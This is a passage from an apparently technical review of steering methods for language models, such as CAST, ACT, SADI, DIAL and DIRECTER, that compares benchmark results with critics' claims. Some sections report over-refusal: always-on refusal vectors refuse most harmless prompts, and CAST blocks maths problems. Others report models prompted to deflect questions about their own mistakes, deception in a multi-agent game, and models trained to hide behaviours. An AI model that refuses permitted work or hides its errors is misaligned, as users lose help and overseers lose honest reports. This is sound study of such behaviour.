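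Steering one to five tokens often kept much of full steering's control and preserved more of the model's capability, although full steering gave stronger control in some settings. Steering five tokens generally gave more control than steering one but reduced capability more. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tended to box mathematical answers, so the plain-text instruction had to counteract that tendency.

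In the final-answer tasks, the early push still influenced the format at the end, even though the model had up to 4,096 tokens in which to reason and answer. A lasting effect on refusals is less surprising, because a single push may be enough to make the model begin with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal follows from that word. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't establish whether the effect usually persists through the words already written or through the altered hidden states in the cache.

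A shorter intervention may need a stronger push. Suppose steering would add λr to several tokens, and someone wants to steer only one of them. Zhu and Zhu show that, if the attention weights stay the same, the vector's strength should be

β = λ × (total attention on all the tokens) / (attention on the one token)

If two tokens have attention shares of 1/4 and 3/4, steering only the first requires a strength of 4λ. Among the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, the one given by this rule matched full steering's attention output most closely. The closest match doesn't necessarily give the best behaviour, since a perfect match would also reproduce the damage full steering does.

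Zhu and Zhu tried ordinary vectors at only four strengths, each ten times the one before, so full steering might have done better in their comparison at a strength in between. Their vectors may also be especially suited to steering at the final prompt token, because they came from hidden states at that token.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, give separate evidence for early steering. They train a vector and its strength together, then add the vector to only a few prompt tokens. On AxBench, this worked better than adding trained vectors throughout the prompt and reply. They say the method works mainly by changing what the KV cache stores. In Qwen2.5-32B, it could still work when the context grew to about 1,000 tokens.

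### Must the direction change at every step?

These experiments weaken the claim that steering needs a new direction at each step. One fixed direction per layer matched or beat prompting for personas in most cases. For several behaviours, a fixed vector at the start of a reply was enough, with no further updates.

The IFEval results give the claim more support, because a single direction couldn't reproduce the effects of some format instructions. Even for those instructions, the model might not need to compute a new direction for every token. A small set of fixed directions, mixed in different proportions as the text develops, might be enough, but Heyman and Vandeputte haven't tested that.

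Prefix Steering also doesn't establish why steering throughout a reply does more damage than stopping early. Kang and Kim suspect that the vector points the wrong way later in the text, but the damage might instead come from adding a correct vector at tokens where no steering is needed. Stopping early avoids both problems, so its success doesn't show which one causes the damage.

The tests so far mostly involve one behaviour per reply, known in advance. If a user becomes upset halfway through a long conversation, a vector from the first turn may by then be too weak or represent the wrong trait. Zhu and Zhu call for tests on longer texts and on tasks that need control at several stages.

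## Can hidden-state steering adapt while the model writes?

Hidden-state steering can vary the vector or its strength across tokens. Kang and Kim name CAST, ACT and SADI as methods that adjust to the text. They accept that these are "adaptive in form", but argue that each can only vary how it applies a concept someone prepared in advance. How far that is true depends on what each method recalculates and how often.

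### CAST: a switch set by the prompt

A plain refusal vector tends to make a model refuse almost everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a condition. Their method, CAST, has a behaviour vector v that pushes towards refusal and a condition vector c that detects a type of prompt:

h′ = h + f αv

f = 1 if sim(h, proj h) > θ, and 0 otherwise

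Here proj h is the part of the hidden state h that lies along c, sim is cosine similarity and θ is a threshold. If h is (3, 4) and c is (1, 0), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. In some layers, steering instead switches on when the similarity is below θ.

To build a condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues had a language model write 90 prompts for each of 45 kinds of harm and paired each prompt with a harmless one. They then searched for the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups. The table shows the percentages of new harmful prompts (first) and new harmless prompts (second) that three models refused.

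| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always on | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 / 0 | 100 / 96 | 91 / 2 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 / 1 | 98 / 92 | 83 / 2 |
| Zephyr Beta | 36 / 0 | 99 / 95 | 88 / 7 |

Developers can also combine conditions, for example to make the model refuse requests that involve either hate speech or legal advice. Reversing a condition makes the model refuse all requests except those about one subject, such as health.

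CAST checks the condition only once, while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt meets it, CAST applies the same vector at the same strength for every token of the reply. If a reply to a harmless-looking prompt becomes harmful halfway through, CAST does not steer it.

The switch can also turn on or stay off at the wrong time. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems in every model tested, because it made the models refuse to answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that, in tests on toxic text, CAST with a strict condition often didn't switch on, so raising the steering strength barely reduced toxicity.

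### ACT: strength set by a classifier

In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) vary the strength of steering towards truthfulness. Their method, ACT, uses in-head vectors because it steers the outputs of attention heads, but Kang and Kim class it as a hidden-state method.

For each question in TruthfulQA, they subtract the average head outputs for false answers from those for true ones. They then group the questions by the direction of this difference, since mistakes about people, for example, may need a different correction from mistakes in logic. Each group c gets its own classifier, which estimates the probability p that a head's output o comes from a truthful answer. The method changes the output to

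o′ = o + Σ_c α(1 − p_c(o) + β) v_c

where v_c is the group's vector, and α and β are constants. If β is 0, an output that the classifier rates 0.9 truthful gets a tenth of the full push, and one rated 0.2 gets four fifths. The calculation repeats for each new token.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on LLaMA-7B. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

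| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 23.1 |
| One vector, constant strength | 27.6 |
| One vector, varying strength | 29.7 |
| Several vectors, constant strength | 40.4 |
| Several vectors, varying strength | 42.3 |

In ACT, varying the strength added only about 2 points, while using several vectors added about 13. But the formula sums the vectors from all the groups, so at constant strength they amount to one fixed vector per head. Most of ACT's gain therefore seems to come from a better or larger fixed vector, and little from adapting to the text.

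The automatic judge may also have overestimated the steered model's truthfulness. It rated 58% of the model's answers truthful, while a panel of ten people rated 48% truthful. For the unsteered model, the figures were 24% and 23%.

ACT's vectors and classifiers all concern truthfulness, but they transfer to other questions. With settings learned from TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 52.5% on real Google queries and from 35.0% to 36.9% on MMLU. Wang, Chen and colleagues say they have not tested ACT on multi-turn conversations.

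### SADI: scaling what is already there

SADI gets its push from the current input. Wang, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, first compare the model's activations on correct and incorrect answers. They find the K elements that differ most and record them in a mask M, a list with 1 for each of these elements and 0 for the rest. For a new input with activations A, the method computes

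A′ = A + δ(A ⊙ M)

where ⊙ multiplies the lists element by element. If A is (2, −1, 3), M is (1, 1, 0) and δ is 0.5, the result is (3, −1.5, 3). The elements can be numbers in the hidden state, neurons in the MLP or the outputs of whole attention heads.

This departs furthest from a fixed concept vector, because the change it makes depends on A and can point in a different direction for each input. Only the mask and δ are fixed. But the mask only marks where correct and incorrect answers differ, without indicating which sign the correct ones have. If the second element in the example is usually positive in correct answers, changing it from −1 to −1.5 moves it the wrong way. Scaling attention keys has the same weakness.

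Wang, Yang and Peng compute A from the last token of the input, so the method adapts once per prompt. When Luo and colleagues used it as a baseline, they applied it at every token, which would let the steering change during a reply.

Wang, Yang and Peng tested whether adapting to the input helps by replacing A in the push with the average difference between correct and incorrect answers, which gives a fixed vector on the same elements. The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat when they steered attention heads.

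| Task | No steering | SADI | Fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 70.8 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| Story endings (StoryCloze) | 65.1 | 79.8 | 69.4 |
| Film review sentiment (SST2) | 88.6 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 41.6 | 44.0 | 41.5 |

The comparison may be unfair to the fixed vector. A difference between two activations is probably much smaller than the activations themselves, so the same δ would steer the model less strongly.

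An ordinary difference-in-means vector came closer, averaging 68.4% over seven multiple-choice tasks, compared with 70.1% for SADI on attention heads. When SADI scaled elements of the hidden state instead, it averaged 66.1%, below the fixed vector. On TruthfulQA, that version raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 33% to 67%, but cut the score for written answers from 66.5 to 25.4. Most of SADI's tests are multiple-choice, so they provide little evidence about whether it can adapt over a long reply.

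### Mixing several prepared vectors

A model may need to show different traits at different tokens of the same response. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how immigration has harmed the job market. A model steered only toward helpfulness might accept the premise, while one steered only against bias might avoid the question.

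Their method, MAT-Steer, has a vector θₖ and a gate Gₖ for each trait k:

a′ = a + Σₖ Gₖ(a) θₖ

Gₖ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wₖ · a + bₖ)))

Here a is a token's activation after attention, and each gate outputs a number between 0 and 1. Ideally, the gate for avoiding bias opens at the word "harmed", and no gate opens at "the". The method then rescales a′ to the original length of a.

Training adjusts the vectors and gates together so that they move activations from undesirable answers towards the range seen in desirable answers, while the gates stay nearly closed where an answer is already good. It also limits how many gates open at one token and keeps the vectors roughly perpendicular, so that they don't cancel each other out.

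Although each vector is fixed, their weighted sum can change direction as the gates change. Suppose the vectors for two traits are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A token with gates of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a push of (0.9, 0.1), almost entirely towards the first trait. Swapping the gates turns the push almost entirely towards the second. With only two prepared traits, the direction can vary by nearly 90 degrees.

Nguyen and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare answers from Llama-3.1-8B on five qualities, including helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. MAT-Steer won 72% of comparisons against inference-time intervention and 56% against LITO, the strongest rival steering method. These figures don't isolate the effect of the gates, because MAT-Steer also learns its vectors differently.

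MAT-Steer applies its gates only to the tokens of the user's query. The gates vary from token to token, but they are all set before the reply begins, so they don't respond to what the model writes. The changes to the query's hidden states still affect the reply through the KV cache.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, April 2026) describes steering that can be turned on or off at each token. It uses a fixed unit vector v̂ that separates responses with a trait from those without it. The projection ρ = h · v̂ measures how far a token's hidden state h lies along v̂, and the boundary between the two groups is at ρ = m.

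If ρ is at least m, the hidden state stays as it is. If ρ is below m, one method moves it to a target value s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ) v̂

The other reflects it across the boundary, with α controlling the strength:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ) v̂

Suppose m is 2, s is 4 and α is 1. The table compares the projections after steering with those produced by a constant push of 3.

| Projection before | Constant push | Move to target | Reflect |
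|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The constant push moves the third token furthest in the desired direction, although it was already on the right side of the boundary. Both selective methods leave it unchanged. Selective steering is simpler than learning a strength for each token from prompted replies, as Heyman and Vandeputte did, because it needs only a direction and a boundary.

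Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B under two kinds of system prompt. One told the model to deflect questions about a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The other told it to dismiss people in distress. For single replies from Llama, steering raised honesty to about 62–77 out of 100 and compassion to 71–78, with coherence mostly near 90. The constant vector also restored both traits, but it harmed general abilities the most.

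The difference mattered more in long conversations. A second, unsteered copy of the model played the user, questioning the assistant about its mistake over five turns or seeking emotional support over ten. With the constant vector, the assistant repeated itself heavily, within replies and across turns. Herbster and colleagues found that the selective methods maintained the trait with much less repetition.

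For these two traits, much of the damage from constant steering seems to come from how strongly it pushes and which tokens it pushes, rather than from the vector pointing the wrong way later in the text. The direction never changed here, yet the text became less repetitive when the method left tokens alone or varied the strength of the push.

The same honesty direction also worked in situations unlike those used to build it. It raised scores on a standard honesty test, reduced deception in a game with several AI players, and doubled the rate at which investigators uncovered behaviours that other researchers had trained models to hide. But honesty was the desired trait throughout each test, so the results don't show what happens when that trait changes.

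### Vectors made from a written description

All the methods so far need examples or training for each trait. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes a way to avoid this with a hypernetwork, a second neural network whose output is a steering vector. The user writes a description of the desired concept, and the network turns it into a vector:

Δ = MLP(final hidden state of the description)

In the best version, the hypernetwork also attends to the main model's hidden states for the user's prompt. The same description can then produce a different vector for each prompt, but the vector stays fixed throughout the reply.

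To train the network, the researchers had it produce a vector for a concept, steered the main model with that vector, and compared the result with an example answer that expresses the concept. They then adjusted the network's weights to reduce the error. After training on many concepts, the network can produce vectors for concepts it wasn't trained on.

On AxBench, HyperSteer scored 1.09 out of 2 in Gemma-2-9B for concepts from its training data and 0.93 for new ones. Difference-in-means vectors, which are built from examples of each concept, scored 0.32. Hidden-state steering therefore need not be limited to a list of prepared traits. HyperSteer appeared nine months before Kang and Kim's paper.

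### Flow-based steering

Adding a vector moves a hidden state in a straight line, whatever its starting point. Flow-based steering instead moves it in several short steps and recalculates the direction after each one. A network u, called a velocity field, takes the current state and a description of the concept, and predicts where to go next:

h ← h + (T/N) u(h, concept)

The method repeats this step N times. The flow time T sets the total length of the process and acts as the steering strength. If u were constant, the steps would add up to Tu, which is ordinary steering with a fixed vector.

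Suppose the hidden state is a single number, u is the distance left to a target of 10, and each step covers half of that distance. A state that starts at 0 moves to 5 and then to 7.5, while a state already at 10 stays there, so the same field pushes tokens by different amounts depending on their current states.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduces a method of this kind called FLAS. The paths it learned were curved and varied substantially between token positions. This is some of the most direct evidence for Kang and Kim's suggestion that the best direction shifts within a text, but it is still indirect, because a network can learn curved paths even if a straight one would have worked almost as well.

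FLAS scored 1.02 on unseen AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-2B and 1.11 with Gemma-2-9B. *Beyond Steering Vector* describes it as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on that test. In a later rerun with Gemma-2-9B, FLAS scored 0.99 and prompting scored 1.06, so FLAS's lead may depend on details of the test.

*UniSteer* (2026) covers a wider range of traits with one network. It uses flow matching, which typically trains a network to predict the direction of travel along a path from a starting point to a target. The user changes the trait by changing only the text description. UniSteer achieved the highest persona scores in all three models tested. It also improved TruthfulQA scores in all three, but beat every other method only in Qwen2.5-7B. Methods trained separately for one concept could match it on that concept.

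### A new direction at every token

*DIAL* (2026) describes a hidden-state method that also takes account of what the model has just written. At each token, a small network called an adapter lets the current hidden state attend to the hidden states of a written instruction and to those of the 16 latest tokens. From the result, it predicts a direction u of length 1 and a threshold τ, and computes

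h′ = h + max(0, τ − u · h) u

If the state is already past the threshold, DIAL leaves it unchanged. This is the same idea as moving a token to a target, except that DIAL chooses a new direction and target each time. It also adjusts the length of the result, a step the formula leaves out.

The training needs no example answers. For each next token, the unsteered model gives one set of probabilities with the instruction in the prompt and another without it. DIAL combines them at an adherence level α:

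target probability ∝ (probability without)^(1−α) × (probability with)^α

Suppose the instruction raises a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.4. At α = 1, the target probability is 0.4, the same as with prompting. It is about 0.21 at α = 0.5 and 0.80 at α = 2. The adapter learns to reproduce these targets without the instruction in the prompt, so it can express a trait more weakly or more strongly than the prompt would.

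The table compares the methods on AxBench in Gemma-2-9B, with DIAL at α = 2. HyperSteer was trained on the 500 standard concepts, but DIAL was not. HyperSteer's score for new concepts comes from a different set, so small differences in that column mean little.

| Method | 500 standard concepts | New concepts | Trained parameters | Training time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 1.09 | 0.93 | 9.2 billion | 102 |
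| FLAS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 256 million | 19 |
| DIAL | 1.06 | 1.04 | 21 million | 4 |
| Prompting | 1.05 | 1.06 | – | – |
| Prompting and DIAL (α = 1) | 1.20 | 1.22 | – | – |

HyperSteer and FLAS also need another language model to write answers that express each training concept. DIAL needs only the text of instructions and requests, in this case 14,880 concept descriptions. In one common software package, DIAL ran at 96% to 99% of the unsteered model's speed, compared with 84% to 86% for FLAS.

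A second version, trained on 98,625 instructions of several kinds, also worked for new personas. In Gemma, the average score for seven personas left out of training rose from 12 without steering to 91 at α = 2, almost the same as the 93 from prompting.

Exact instructions were harder. On IFEval, Gemma met every constraint in 10% of prompts without the instructions, 54% with DIAL alone, 73% with ordinary prompting and 77% with both. DIAL alone therefore did much worse than prompting, even though its direction changes at every token. All 25 types of constraint had appeared in training, though not in the same words.

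These results don't show how much changing the direction helps. *DIAL* also differs from FLAS in its training and in how it sets the strength, and either could explain its higher scores. A version of *DIAL* that keeps the first token's direction for the whole reply would be a better comparison.

### What each method adapts

The table compares these methods on the five meanings of "static." A feature marked "token" can change at each generated token, one marked "prompt" is set before the reply begins, and one marked "fixed" stays the same for every prompt.

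| Method | Direction | Strength | Token positions | Layer | Traits available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Fixed | Prompt (on or off) | Fixed | Fixed | Prepared vectors |
| ACT | Token, within prepared vectors | Token | Fixed | Fixed | Truthfulness |
| SADI | Prompt | Prompt | Fixed | Fixed | Prepared masks |
| MAT-Steer | Prompt, within prepared vectors | Prompt | Prompt | Fixed | Trained traits |
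| Selective steering | Fixed | Token | Token | Fixed | Prepared vectors |
| HyperSteer | Prompt | Prompt | Fixed | Fixed | Written descriptions |
| FLAS and UniSteer | Token | Token | Fixed | Fixed | Written descriptions |
| DIAL | Token | Token | Token | Fixed | Written instructions |

Kang and Kim are right that the three methods they name depend on prepared concepts. CAST can't refuse a kind of request that no condition vector detects, and ACT can't make a reply gentler. Kang and Kim are also right that CAST doesn't respond to what the model writes. But ACT does, and SADI's push isn't limited to one prepared direction.

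The charge doesn't hold for hidden-state steering in general. HyperSteer, FLAS, UniSteer and DIAL are all trained beforehand, yet they can steer towards concepts that nobody prepared individually. Flow-based steering and DIAL can also change the steering direction at every token. It is less clear how well these methods handle traits very different from their training data, because the tests used unseen concepts and personas of the same general kinds as those in training.

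Even a method that can change direction still needs a person to choose which trait to steer toward. If a user becomes upset halfway through a conversation, DIAL won't make the replies gentler unless someone has written an instruction to do so, and attention reweighting has the same limitation. CAST could in principle do it without an instruction, by using a distress vector to check each new message and switching on an empathy vector when needed, but only if a developer had expected the situation and prepared both vectors.

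## Can attention steering correct itself at each step?

Kang and Kim object that PASTA and SpotLight use fixed settings, although the right amount of emphasis may change from one token to the next. Their alternative, DIRECTER (dynamic rejection steering), tries strong key scaling first at each token, then weakens it if the resulting token is implausible under the unsteered model.

DIRECTER is meant to prevent oversteering. The project page, *Enhancing Instruction Following via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), gives the example of a user who wants a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, without commas. Under static steering, the model writes that it will leave out "such marks" but doesn't provide the itinerary. With DIRECTER, it starts describing the trip.

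### The loop

DIRECTER does the following for each new token:

1. It runs the model without steering, which gives every possible next token a probability p.
2. It multiplies the keys of the instruction span by α in every layer and runs the model again.
3. It finds the steered run's top token and looks up that token's probability in the unsteered run. It accepts the steered result if

   p(steered top token) ≥ β · p(unsteered top token)

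   where β is a number between 0 and 1.
4. If the test fails, it steers only half as many layers and tries again.
5. If no attempt passes, it uses the unsteered result.

In a model with 32 layers, DIRECTER can therefore try 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 layers before it stops. Kang and Kim set α to 100 and β to 0.5 in their main experiments.

Suppose the three most likely tokens have unsteered probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. With β at 0.5, a token needs an unsteered probability of at least 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 to pass. If steering makes the second token the most likely, it passes and DIRECTER outputs it. If steering makes the third token the most likely, it fails, even if its steered probability is close to 1, and DIRECTER tries again with 16 layers.

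Now suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15. The threshold is 0.40, so only the first token can pass. Steering could not change which token ranks first, so DIRECTER skips it and avoids the extra runs. Skipping it doesn't change the output in Kang and Kim's experiments, because the model always writes its top token.

### What the test prevents

The same rule limits which tokens DIRECTER can replace. If the unsteered model gives its top token probability p, any other token has probability at most 1 − p. Another token can therefore pass only if 1 − p ≥ βp, which means p ≤ 1 / (1 + β). With β at 0.5, DIRECTER cannot replace a token whose unsteered probability is above two thirds.

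DIRECTER can still write tokens that break the instruction. If the user has banned commas but the unsteered model gives a comma a probability of 0.70, no other token can reach the threshold of 0.35, so DIRECTER writes the comma.

Small changes can still add up. At each step, the unsteered run takes as input the text written so far, including any words that resulted from steering. In one of Kang and Kim's examples, the user asks for the answer to a maths problem in JSON. The unsteered model starts with "To find out" and continues in ordinary prose. With DIRECTER, it starts with a curly bracket, which presumably makes the rest of the JSON much more plausible.

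The loop checks whether each token is plausible, but not whether the reply follows the instruction. Every token starts with all layers steered, and the loop can only reduce that number, so DIRECTER does not steer harder after the model breaks a rule.

*The Safety Operator* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2026) points out that DIRECTER and SpotLight can hold back extra emphasis but can't push an instruction's effect below its unsteered level. If a safety instruction already makes a model refuse harmless requests, DIRECTER can at most avoid making this worse.

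### Ranking the layers

When a token fails the test, DIRECTER drops the layers where steering has the least influence. It ranks the layers once, after the model has read the prompt and before it starts to write. To do so, it scales the instruction's keys in one layer ℓ at a time and measures the effect on attention in every layer j:

sensitivity(ℓ) = average over j of [d(inⱼ, out′ⱼ) + d(in′ⱼ, outⱼ)]

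inⱼ is the hidden state that enters attention in layer j, and outⱼ is attention's output. A prime marks values from the steered run, and d is cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The first term reflects changes in the layer's output, and the second reflects changes that reach its input from earlier layers. The full formula also subtracts the unsteered distances, but these are the same for every ℓ, so they don't affect the order.

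The ranking needs no dataset, unlike PASTA's search for heads. Kang and Kim used IFEval and Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the ranking helps. Each score averages the percentage of prompts where the model met every constraint and the percentage of individual constraints it met.

| Version | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 77.5 |
| DIRECTER | 81.8 |
| Layers in random order | 80.2 |
| Most sensitive layers dropped first | 79.0 |
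| Random prompt tokens steered instead of the instruction | 79.2 |

With a random order, DIRECTER still gains 2.7 of its 4.3 points, so the ranking helps but most of the gain doesn't depend on it.

Steering random tokens still gains 1.7 points. Kang and Kim take this as a sign that a partly wrong instruction span does no harm. The gain also suggests that some of DIRECTER's improvement may not come from emphasising the instruction. The evidence is weak, though, because the random-token scores varied by about 1.1 points and some of the random tokens may have belonged to the instruction.

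### Results on Llama-3.1-8B

The main experiments use three benchmarks: IFEval, LIFBench and GSM8K-Format. LIFBench tests instructions about long lists and documents. Kang and Kim removed its longest texts to fit their hardware, leaving 467 of its 2,766 samples. They built GSM8K-Format from school maths problems. The model must give its solution as JSON, and the benchmark scores the format and the answer separately.

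"Few-shot" in the table means adding worked examples to the prompt. The overall average covers two scores from IFEval, three from LIFBench and two from the maths problems.

| Method | IFEval | LIFBench | Maths format | Maths answer | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.5 | 57.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 70.0 |
| Few-shot | 78.5 | 51.8 | 98.9 | 87.1 | 71.2 |
| PASTA, tuned | 79.9 | 58.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 | 71.0 |
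| SpotLight, tuned | 79.9 | 57.0 | 95.4 | 78.7 | 72.1 |
| DIRECTER | 81.8 | 62.0 | 99.1 | 86.9 | 76.5 |

The maths problems show oversteering most clearly. PASTA made the model write valid JSON almost every time, but correct answers fell from 82.7% to 62.7%. They fell to 48.1% with PASTA and 38.0% with SpotLight when each method used its developers' recommended settings. DIRECTER improved the format as much as PASTA did, and correct answers rose.

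Few-shot prompting did equally well on these problems without any steering. Better JSON alone accounts for about 43% of DIRECTER's gain in the overall average over the unsteered model. On LIFBench, however, few-shot prompting lowered the score by almost 6 points, while DIRECTER raised it by more than 4.

DIRECTER did not seem to make the writing worse. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated the quality of its IFEval responses 4.40 out of 5, compared with 4.39 without steering. It also judged that 91.7% of the responses completed the task, up from 84.8%. When ten people rated responses to 50 of the prompts, the increase in task completion was smaller, from 84.0% to 85.9%, and they rated text quality the same with and without steering.

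### Other models

DIRECTER's advantage on IFEval was less consistent in other models.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.3 | 63.9 | 72.4 | 81.6 |
| Few-shot | 56.0 | 67.8 | 71.5 | 81.9 |
| PASTA, tuned | 59.7 | 65.2 | 73.0 | 80.1 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 60.6 | 62.8 | 74.9 | 81.7 |
| DIRECTER | 61.6 | 67.1 | 74.4 | 83.5 |

SpotLight scored highest with Qwen2.5-7B, and few-shot prompting scored highest with Qwen2.5-3B. DIRECTER gained only 0.3 points with the smallest model, but it was the only method in the table that never scored below the unsteered model.

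DIRECTER also needs little tuning. It still beat the unsteered model in all four cases when β was changed to 0.3 or 0.7. With β at 0.3, it scored 76.1 on Qwen2.5-7B, higher than SpotLight's score.

### Were the rival methods at their best?

Kang and Kim probably did not find the best attention heads for PASTA. They used 10 examples each for IFEval and the maths problems, and 11 for LIFBench. If each example is scored as right or wrong, ten examples give only 11 possible scores, far too few to rank the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B reliably. A search with 1,000 examples per task, like the one Zhang and colleagues ran, would take more than a million runs of the model.

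Kang and Kim deliberately used few examples because they wanted to compare methods that work without extensive preparation. The results are therefore good evidence that DIRECTER beats PASTA when PASTA has had only a limited search, but they don't show how the two compare after a full search.

SpotLight's code was not public, so Kang and Kim wrote their own version from the description. In their tests, the unsteered model met every constraint on 73.5% of IFEval prompts, compared with 42% in Venkateswaran and Contractor's. Steering with SpotLight's recommended target of 0.3 lowered Kang and Kim's score to 59.7%, while a target of 0.1 raised it to 76.3%. The unsteered scores differ so much that the two set-ups can't have been equivalent, and it is hard to say how well SpotLight works in general.

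Kang and Kim ran the tuned versions of PASTA and SpotLight on every benchmark with the settings that worked best on IFEval. Tuning them separately for each benchmark might have reduced the damage to maths answers. DIRECTER didn't get separate tuning either, so its ability to work with one setting is a practical advantage.

### Fixed against adaptive strength

Kang and Kim tested whether steering strength needs to change during a reply by comparing DIRECTER with versions that always steered the same number of top-ranked layers. Steering one or two layers helped slightly on IFEval, but accuracy fell steeply as the number grew. DIRECTER did substantially better than every fixed version. They conclude that no single strength is best at every step.

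That conclusion goes a little too far, because the plausibility test both changes the number of steered layers and blocks tokens to which the unsteered model assigns low probability. The fixed versions seem to have had neither feature. A better control would always steer the same number of layers and use the unsteered token whenever the test failed. If this control performed as well as DIRECTER, blocking unlikely tokens would explain the gain without adjustments to the steering strength.

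The test can also improve other methods. Kang and Kim added it to PASTA, starting with the recommended scaling factor of 0.01 and weakening the steering by raising the factor to 0.1, then to 1, which means no steering. For SpotLight, they lowered the target share of attention from 0.3 to zero in steps of 0.1. Both methods did much better on IFEval with the test than without it, although neither matched DIRECTER.

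In one example, the user asked for a blog post and told the model to start by repeating the request. With ordinary PASTA, the model instead copied the instruction to repeat the request. With the plausibility test, it repeated the request and then wrote the post. Emphasizing an instruction too much can therefore prevent the model from following it.

The choice of test also matters. Kang and Kim tried replacing DIRECTER's usual test with Kullback–Leibler or Jensen–Shannon divergence, two standard measures of how far the whole steered distribution has moved from the unsteered one. On part of IFEval, the unsteered model scored 72.6, and DIRECTER scored 78.2 with its usual test but no more than 74.8 with either divergence. They attribute the gap to many small changes among unlikely tokens, which can make the divergence large even when the top token is acceptable.

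### Speed

Ranking the layers raises DIRECTER's average time to the first token from 0.028 to 1.16 seconds. After that, the skip rule keeps the slowdown small. Overall, DIRECTER produces about 16% fewer tokens per second than the unsteered model, but more than twice as many as Kang and Kim's version of SpotLight.

DIRECTER raises the average time per token by about 20%, which gives a rough idea of how often it steers. If each attempt takes as long as an ordinary run of the model, DIRECTER can make only about one attempt for every five tokens, which would leave at least four tokens in five unsteered.

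Herbster and colleagues' selective hidden-state steering also leaves some tokens unsteered, and it reduced repetition. Some of DIRECTER's ability to preserve text quality may therefore come from steering few tokens rather than from working inside attention.

### What adapts and what stays fixed

At each token, DIRECTER determines whether to steer and how many layers to use. The scaling factor α, the threshold β and the instruction span stay the same throughout the reply. So does the order of the layers, which DIRECTER calculates once for each prompt. Since it always removes layers from the bottom of this list, it can steer the first 4 layers on the list or the first 8, but it can't switch to a different group during the reply.

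DIRECTER therefore adapts how strongly it steers more than what it steers toward. As with other forms of reweighting, the model's own attention selects between parts of the instruction.

The fixed span is a problem when a prompt mixes the task with the instructions. Kang and Kim also tested IFEval's original prompts instead of the rewritten ones, and had Llama-3.1-8B find the instruction in each prompt. DIRECTER then raised the score from 78.3 to 80.1, less than half of its gain on the rewritten prompts. One prompt asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote. The model picked out "ask them to go and vote" and missed the lowercase rule.

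A method could in principle update the emphasised span while the model writes. *DySCO* (2026) describes using retrieval heads, which find and copy relevant text from the context, to scale attention during generation. A steering method might use these heads to choose which part of a long prompt to emphasise next.

### No comparison with hidden-state steering

Kang and Kim argue that hidden-state methods struggle to adapt to a developing text, but their main experiments compare DIRECTER only with prompting, PASTA and SpotLight, none of which is a hidden-state method. The results therefore support adding a plausibility test to attention reweighting. They don't show whether attention reweighting adapts better than a concept vector.

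The appendices test refusal and factual correction, two common uses of hidden-state steering. Kang and Kim put a suitable instruction before each request and treated it as the instruction span. On 660 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, the share of correct responses rose from 59.9% to 63.3%. On 210 prompts containing false statements, the share of responses that corrected the error rose from 94.3% to 96.7%, a difference of five prompts. Again, the only comparison is with the unsteered model, although a refusal vector or a method such as CAST would have been an obvious baseline.

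Kang and Kim also added the refusal instruction to a fifth of the IFEval prompts, where it was irrelevant. DIRECTER scored 72.9 and the unsteered model scored 69.1. They conclude that adding the instruction does no harm, but both scores come from prompts that contain it. Measuring its effect would require a score for the same prompts without the instruction.

The plausibility test doesn't require attention steering, only the steered and unsteered probabilities for the next token. A developer could add a concept vector at several layers, run the test, and steer fewer layers when the test fails. Some hidden-state steering already uses feedback. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed vector only at some tokens, and is more likely to add it when recent tokens have fallen short of the target trait. This lets it respond when a reply is drifting off target,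 which DIRECTER cannot detect.

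## Which traits can pre-computed vectors produce?

Kang and Kim also object that a concept vector covers only a trait someone defined in advance. This could mean that researchers have made vectors for too few traits, that some traits are hard to steer even with a vector, or that vectors work on the kind of text they came from but fail on other kinds. Making more vectors would solve only the first problem.

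### Vectors for 500 concepts

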